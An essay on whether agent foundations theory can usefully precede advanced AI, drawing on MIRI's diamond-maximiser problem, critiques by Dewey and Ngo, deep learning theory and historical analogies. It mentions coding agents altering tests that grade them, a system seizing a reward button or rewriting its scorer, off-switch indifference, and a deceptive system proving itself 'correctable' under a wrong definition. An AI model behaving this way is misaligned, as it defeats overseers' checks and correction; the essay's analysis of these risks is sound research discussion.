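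Something similar happened in machine learning. For decades, theorists bounded a system's errors on new data by measuring how many different patterns it could fit. If a system could fit anything, the bounds gave no useful limit. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised the labels. The bounds were therefore useless for these networks, yet the same networks did well on new pictures after training on correct labels. The theorems were right, but they didn't explain the systems people were using.

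LeCun's explanation of why theory usually comes late gives a general reason to expect this. If theorists study complex phenomena only once the phenomena matter in practice, the little theory that precedes a technology will tend to be about whatever was simple enough to study. MIRI's researchers already had a practical motive, since they thought lives depended on the answer. But they had no advanced AI system to examine, so they still had to simplify, and they did so deliberately.

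### Making diamond

MIRI chose its problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were much easier. In its example, the task is to program a vast computer to make diamond. This is easier because the programmers have practically unlimited computing power and don't have to describe anything as complicated as human values.

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) precisely defines the system's goal as maximising the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A reader noticed that an earlier version said three, which describes graphite.

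Programmers know how to make a system predict its observations if it has unlimited computing power. The system treats every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about what is producing the observations. It discards the programs that contradict the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones among the rest. In Solomonoff induction, the ideal form of this method, a program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Suppose the data so far are 010101. A 10-bit program that repeats 01 forever fits, and so does a 16-bit program that prints 010101 and then only ones. The shorter program gets 2⁶, or 64, times the weight, so if these were the only two candidates, the system would put the odds that the next digit is 0 at 64 to 1.

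Prediction is enough if the goal is a score that the system observes. MIRI imagines a box that displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. The system can use each hypothesis to predict which answers will score well, and give those. But the box has to be indestructible. Otherwise, an exhaustive search would very likely find that the best plan is to open the box and change how it scores answers.

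A system that makes diamond must rank its plans by how much diamond it predicts they will produce, but it can't find the diamond in hypotheses that are black boxes. A person could press a button whenever the system made some diamond, but then its goal would be button presses, and the system would have a reason to seize the button. Programmers could write a model with labelled atoms by hand, but the labels might no longer apply once the system learned better physics.

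Yudkowsky simplifies the problem further by putting the computer outside the world it models and removing any other agent that could predict its choices. He thinks the main remaining difficulty is finding the diamond in a world model that keeps changing. MIRI concludes that researchers who can't solve the problem with these advantages are probably missing an important concept and aren't ready to design a practical system.

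This reasoning works only if the simplified problem is easier than the one people care about. Paul Christiano commented on Yudkowsky's page that he doubted it was much easier.

### Whether unlimited computing power helps

One reader of MIRI's essay argued that more computing power could make the problem harder, because the system would predict the future in such detail that nobody could define a sensible goal in terms of it. Soares replied that a programmer can always leave some of the power unused.

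Another reader granted this but thought that assuming unlimited computing power could still lead researchers to the wrong question. A system with that much power can replace everything it knows with a single particle-level model, and then it has to find carbon in that model. A real system could never have enough computing power to do this. It would use a chemist's model for some purposes and a physicist's for others, and it would build the detailed models to serve goals already stated in the coarser ones. Researchers would then need to know how to keep the links between its models reliable. The reader expected ordinary machine learning experiments to answer that, because no general AI system could work without such links.

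The history of cryptography shows that the choice of idealisation matters. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* compares cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. In 1949 Shannon assumed an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power and proved that a message can be perfectly secret only if the secret key is at least as long as the message, a requirement too inconvenient for most purposes. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman assumed an eavesdropper with limited computing power and showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a public line. Online shopping relies on methods descended from theirs. Nobody could have found their method by studying eavesdroppers with unlimited computing power, who can break any such scheme. Shannon's theory was still useful, because later cryptographers defined practical security by relaxing his definition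 of perfect secrecy.

The first reader also thought that the best practical systems would be sets of approximations too complicated to analyse formally. Soares answered that people could have said the same in the 1970s about expert systems, which reasoned with large collections of hand-written rules. He said that a whole class of improvised methods became obsolete once Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent causes and probabilities in a network. The reader replied that Pearl's methods had quickly replaced or supplemented expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. Elsewhere, the reader said, hand-written rules lasted for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

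Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how her AI system builds its model of the world. He expected her to explain an algorithm. He wondered whether his opponent expected her to say that she didn't know either, and that "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Developers today would have to give an answer much like the second. This counts against Soares's forecast but hardly against his concern, since he thought building powerful systems this way was dangerous.

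Work on language models has also solved part of the diamond problem without help from agent foundations. The models can describe diamond as a gem, as a lattice of atoms or in terms of electrons, and switch between these descriptions as needed, much as the second reader predicted. But a system can have an accurate concept of diamond without having the goal of making it. Nobody can yet reliably find the part of a network that determines its goal, or say whether that goal would survive a large change in the network's knowledge.

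### Dewey's reservations

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his doubts about highly reliable agent designs. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for them. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave a mature version of this research about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10 per cent chance given the other research he expected.

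His main reason was that he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for how an AI system should reason had helped anyone design or repair a real one. The closest work was on Solomonoff induction and on AIXI, which extends it to choosing actions, and nobody seemed to have applied either to a practical system. He thought that if such theories were going to describe advanced AI, some should already be useful for current AI. He granted that one might describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, but the description might not reveal how the network would fail.

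He also noted that there was little enthusiasm for MIRI's work among AI researchers outside MIRI, including the academics whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review its papers. He didn't treat this as decisive, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, and he believed that it was a significant advance in philosophy. But he had independent reasons to trust the decision theory, and none to trust the rest of MIRI's work.

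Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, and that Bayesian probability was a better example of what basic theory can do. He also said that an AI system needn't be "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. He worried about small mistakes early in a design that become very hard to correct later. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this has caused security flaws ever since.

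The example shows that early choices can cause serious problems later, but it doesn't show that theory would have prevented this one. Storing the length was a known alternative that needed no new mathematics. Experience of what attackers do would have helped C's designers more than theory.

Dewey's expectations in 2017 about which systems people would build have held up so far. Much of the chance he gave MIRI's approach depended on advanced AI looking quite different from the machine learning of the time, and it hasn't yet. He preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and developers do train their models on human writing and human ratings. But he hoped that such systems would be safe because people would endorse each step of their reasoning. Developers now also reward models for reaching the right answer, whether or not anyone would endorse the steps,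 which removes some of that protection.

### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Ngo traced his scepticism about agent foundations to a disagreement about what kind of thing intelligence is. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation. Biologists find evolutionary fitness just as indispensable, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on most of its body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". He thought intelligence was probably more like fitness, since both human minds and neural networks are messy.

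One reply was that biologists do have good mathematical theories of evolution, even though no theory describes every quirk of every species. Ngo answered that these theories are too general to help anyone build an animal or understand how one works. A similarly general theory of intelligence might establish that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, but that wouldn't make anyone safer. His opponent thought he had chosen the wrong task, because building something like a bird from scratch, rather than modifying an existing bird, might well require a general theory of machines that maintain and copy themselves.

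On this point neural networks favour Ngo, because their developers don't design them part by part. They are more like breeders, who select for results without understanding how an animal's genes produce them. But breeders have some useful theory too. If a farmer breeds only from animals that exceed the herd's average by an amount *S*, the next generation will exceed it by about

*R* = *h*² × *S*

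where *h*² is the share of the variation that animals pass on to their offspring. If *h*² is 0.3 and the chosen cows give 1,000 litres more milk than average, and the bulls are of similar merit, their daughters should give about 300 litres more. The farmer needs to know nothing about genes, but he does need a measured value of *h*², which he can get only from real herds.

Another reader defended the search for simple laws with a story about two groups of astronomers. One group insists that planets move in circles, while the other says that nature is too complicated for any rule. The first group is wrong about the circles, but the people who eventually find the right law will be following its approach. Ngo agreed about planets but suggested imagining the same argument among people studying what makes start-ups succeed. There, he said, those who experiment would probably learn more than those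 who write elegant equations.

Ngo later said that the real disagreement was about how much we can learn from the extreme case of unlimited intelligence about the systems we are worried about. By 2025 he had written that he now held something very close to the view he had criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he explains that he thinks the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics could improve alignment research. His change of mind suggests a safer way to look for these principles, because researchers can compare a theory of agents with companies and governments, which already exist, but it isn't evidence that anyone has found the principles.

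### The agents of 2014 and today's language models

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda covered world-models, decision theory, reasoning under uncertainty, how an agent could trust a successor more capable than itself, how to design agents that tolerate their designers' errors, and how to specify what people value. In most of this work, the agent has a goal, a model of the world, and a procedure that uses the model to pursue the goal. A language model, by contrast, starts out as a predictor of text. Its developers don't write a goal into it, and rewording a request can change what it does.

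Alex Altair runs Dovetail, a research group that, according to *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, aims to make the arrival of powerful AI safer through foundational mathematics. In *Agent foundations* (2025), he wrote that he was trying to understand something that hadn't happened yet, and that he couldn't experiment on powerful agents because there weren't any. An anonymous critic replied at length that people and current AI systems were both fairly intelligent agents that could be studied. If the theory didn't apply to either, the critic saw no reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI. The critic also quoted Soares's own prediction that the first artificial minds would be a mess with no clearly separate goal.

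Altair replied that he did want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He said that he worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched reality, but that after more than three years he had nothing definite enough to test and might need another several years.

Supporters of theory-first research have evidence that the old idealisations were partly right. Developers now train language models by trial and error to complete long tasks, which makes the models behave more like agents with goals. Developers have also caught coding agents altering the tests meant to grade their work, as one would expect from MIRI's destructible box. Companies run thousands of copies of the same model at once, so it is no longer far-fetched that an AI system would have to deal with a copy of itself.

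Even Solomonoff induction has some support. Cole Wyeth, commenting on Altair's post, said he had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution without special training, and that apparently they do. He called the connection very loose. The result helps a little to meet Dewey's demand for a theory that applies to current systems, but a developer can't use it to predict when a model will fail.

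A supporter could also say that the theory is about later systems, which will be closer to the ideal. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to check before people need it. A theory of the extreme case should at least become more accurate as systems become more capable, so supporters should be able to name something measurable that is moving toward the ideal. One candidate comes from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who found in 2025 that larger language models expressed more consistent preferences than smaller ones. This is the right kind of study, although answers to survey questions are weak evidence of what a system will do.

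Theorists who succeeded before a machine existed could usually already study the thing their theories described. Turing analysed the steps of a person calculating with pencil and paper. Shannon had the rules of chess, and Frisch and Peierls had measurements of uranium. Agent foundations researchers are in a similar position only if people, companies and current AI systems are examples of what they are describing, which is a reason to test their ideas on those examples now.

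### Theory that follows the artefact

The objection about wrong guesses doesn't apply to theorists who study existing neural networks. LeCun favoured such work. He told Rahimi to do it himself if he was unhappy with the field's understanding, and he helped organise a February 2018 workshop on deep learning for mathematicians.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that parts of such a theory are already emerging and that it will be a "mechanics" of the learning process. The evidence includes simplified networks for which mathematicians can solve the learning process exactly, and limiting cases such as networks of infinite width.

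The smallest solvable network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and has to learn to multiply by *s*. Training repeatedly adjusts both numbers to reduce the squared error. If they start out small and equal, their product *u* = *ab* changes at a rate

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

Learning is therefore slow while *u* is tiny, then speeds up, then levels off as *u* approaches *s*. Early on, *u* grows exponentially at a rate of about 2*s*, so a network learns a pattern twice as strong in roughly half the time. Larger networks of this kind can learn the patterns in their data in distinct steps, strongest first, and researchers often see sudden steps when training practical networks too.

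The theory of wide networks has led to more practical results. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues used the mathematics of very wide networks to work out how settings such as the size of each training adjustment should change as a network gets wider. They tuned a 40-million-parameter language model and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion parameters. The tuning took about 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model.

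Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory corrects an older theory that doesn't fit neural networks. Classical statistics usually assumes that a model has a single best setting and that its error rises in every direction from there, but a neural network can have many best settings. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *a* × *b*, and the right answer is always zero. The network is perfect whenever *a* or *b* is zero. If *a* and *b* can each be anything from −1 to 1, the error (*ab*)² is below 0.0001 for about 5.6 per cent of settings. If the error were *a*² + *b*², which has a single best setting, it would be that low for only 0.008 per cent.

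The classical theory penalises a model with *d* parameters for complexity by about (*d*/2) log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. In Watanabe's theory the penalty is about *λ* log *n*, and *λ* is smaller when more parameter settings work nearly as well as the best. In the example, *λ* is 1/2, while *d*/2 is 1. This helps explain why a network with enormously many parameters can behave like a much simpler model. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated a local version of *λ* while training small transformers and found that it changed at recognisable stages, for instance when a network learned to continue repeated sequences.

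Alignment researchers hope that such measurements will one day show when a network acquires a dangerous way of solving its tasks. That is still a long way off, because a theory of how quickly a network learns doesn't predict what the network will try to do. The theory may also arrive too late, or apply only to the networks of a few years ago. But the networks it describes already exist, and researchers can find out within weeks if a prediction is wrong.

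### Limits and dead ends

An engineer can benefit from a theory without getting an invention from it. In *How theory can help AI safety*, Dovetail hopes that agent foundations will produce results that steer engineers towards some kinds of work and away from others. It doesn't expect the field to produce numbers that a programmer could put straight into a system.

One of Dovetail's examples is chaos theory, which gives meteorologists a strong reason not to try to forecast the weather on a particular day a month ahead. If a small error in measuring the atmosphere doubles every two days, it grows more than 30,000-fold in 30 days. Measuring everything ten times as accurately would extend the forecast by less than a week, because the error would grow back to its old size after little more than three doublings.

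Other results are useful even though they are rough. Programmers prefer a method whose running time grows with the square of the amount of data to one whose running time grows with the cube, and they seldom need to calculate either time exactly. Dovetail expects most of its results to be rough in this way. It might show, for example, that under certain assumptions the chance of some outcome shrinks towards zero as a system becomes more capable.

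Carnot's limit on heat engines is a better example than any of these, because it came after the first machines but before many others. An engine that takes in heat at a temperature *T*ₕ and gives it out at *T*꜀, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most a fraction

1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ

of that heat into work. With steam at 105°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is about 17 per cent. An inventor who claimed to get 25 per cent from such an engine must have made a mistake, and nobody would need to inspect the machine to know it. The formula also shows where to look for improvement. With steam at 200°C, the limit is about 34 per cent, though steam that hot normally means high pressure, with all its dangers.

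The limit holds for every engine that runs on heat, including ones Carnot never imagined. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine as close as possible to Carnot's ideal. He had to give up his first plan because it required impractical pressures, but by 1897 he had an engine that turned about 26 per cent of its fuel's heat into work, far more than ordinary steam engines did. So a theory can be right about a machine nobody has built, if the theory depends only on features the machine is sure to have.

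A proof that a machine can't do something can mislead people who forget which machines it covers. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about what perceptrons, an early type of neural network, could not do. A simple perceptron takes inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and answers yes if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is greater than zero. It can't learn to answer yes only when one input is 1 and the other is 0. Answering yes in those two cases requires *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. But answering no when both inputs are 0 and when both are 1 requires *b* ≤ 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0, a contradiction. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to a network with a second layer, which can do the task easily. Many people took the book as a reason to abandon neural networks, although historians disagree about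 how much it contributed to the field's decline.

Agent foundations has produced some useful negative results. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong analysed a proposal to make an agent indifferent to whether people press its off switch. They found that such an agent would have no incentive to keep the switch working. This result is a reason to be wary of similar proposals for real systems, though researchers would still have to check whether a trained network shares the relevant features of the idealised agent.

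Alignment has no equivalent of Carnot's limit. Dovetail would like to know, for instance, how good the future is likely to be if an AI system maximises a goal that only roughly matches human values. Many people's fears about AI depend on the answer, and Dovetail says nobody has a theorem to justify an answer.

### AI systems that prove theorems

The usual delay between a technology and its theory could become much shorter if AI systems can do in a month what would have taken theorists decades. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led about a quarter of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision.

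MIRI's researchers warned that it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable ones. Computer-checked proofs partly address this problem, because nobody has to trust the system that wrote a proof if a simple program can verify every step. But the program can't verify that the definitions describe the right thing. It would have accepted Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons, for example, even though those theorems didn't cover networks with more layers.

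Fast, automated proofs could help researchers choose better definitions. If an AI system can work out the consequences of a hundred definitions of a correctable agent in a week, researchers can discard the ones that lead to absurd results. They would then have to compare the rest with real systems, and AI can help with those experiments too. Automation will therefore probably help most with the theory of networks that already exist, because researchers can take measurements from those networks.

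Somebody still has to judge which definitions will fit systems that don't exist yet. If developers leave that to AI as well, a deceptive system could offer them a valid proof that it is correctable, using a slightly wrong definition of "correctable". They will be tempted to leave it to AI because it will have read every manuscript and they won't have.
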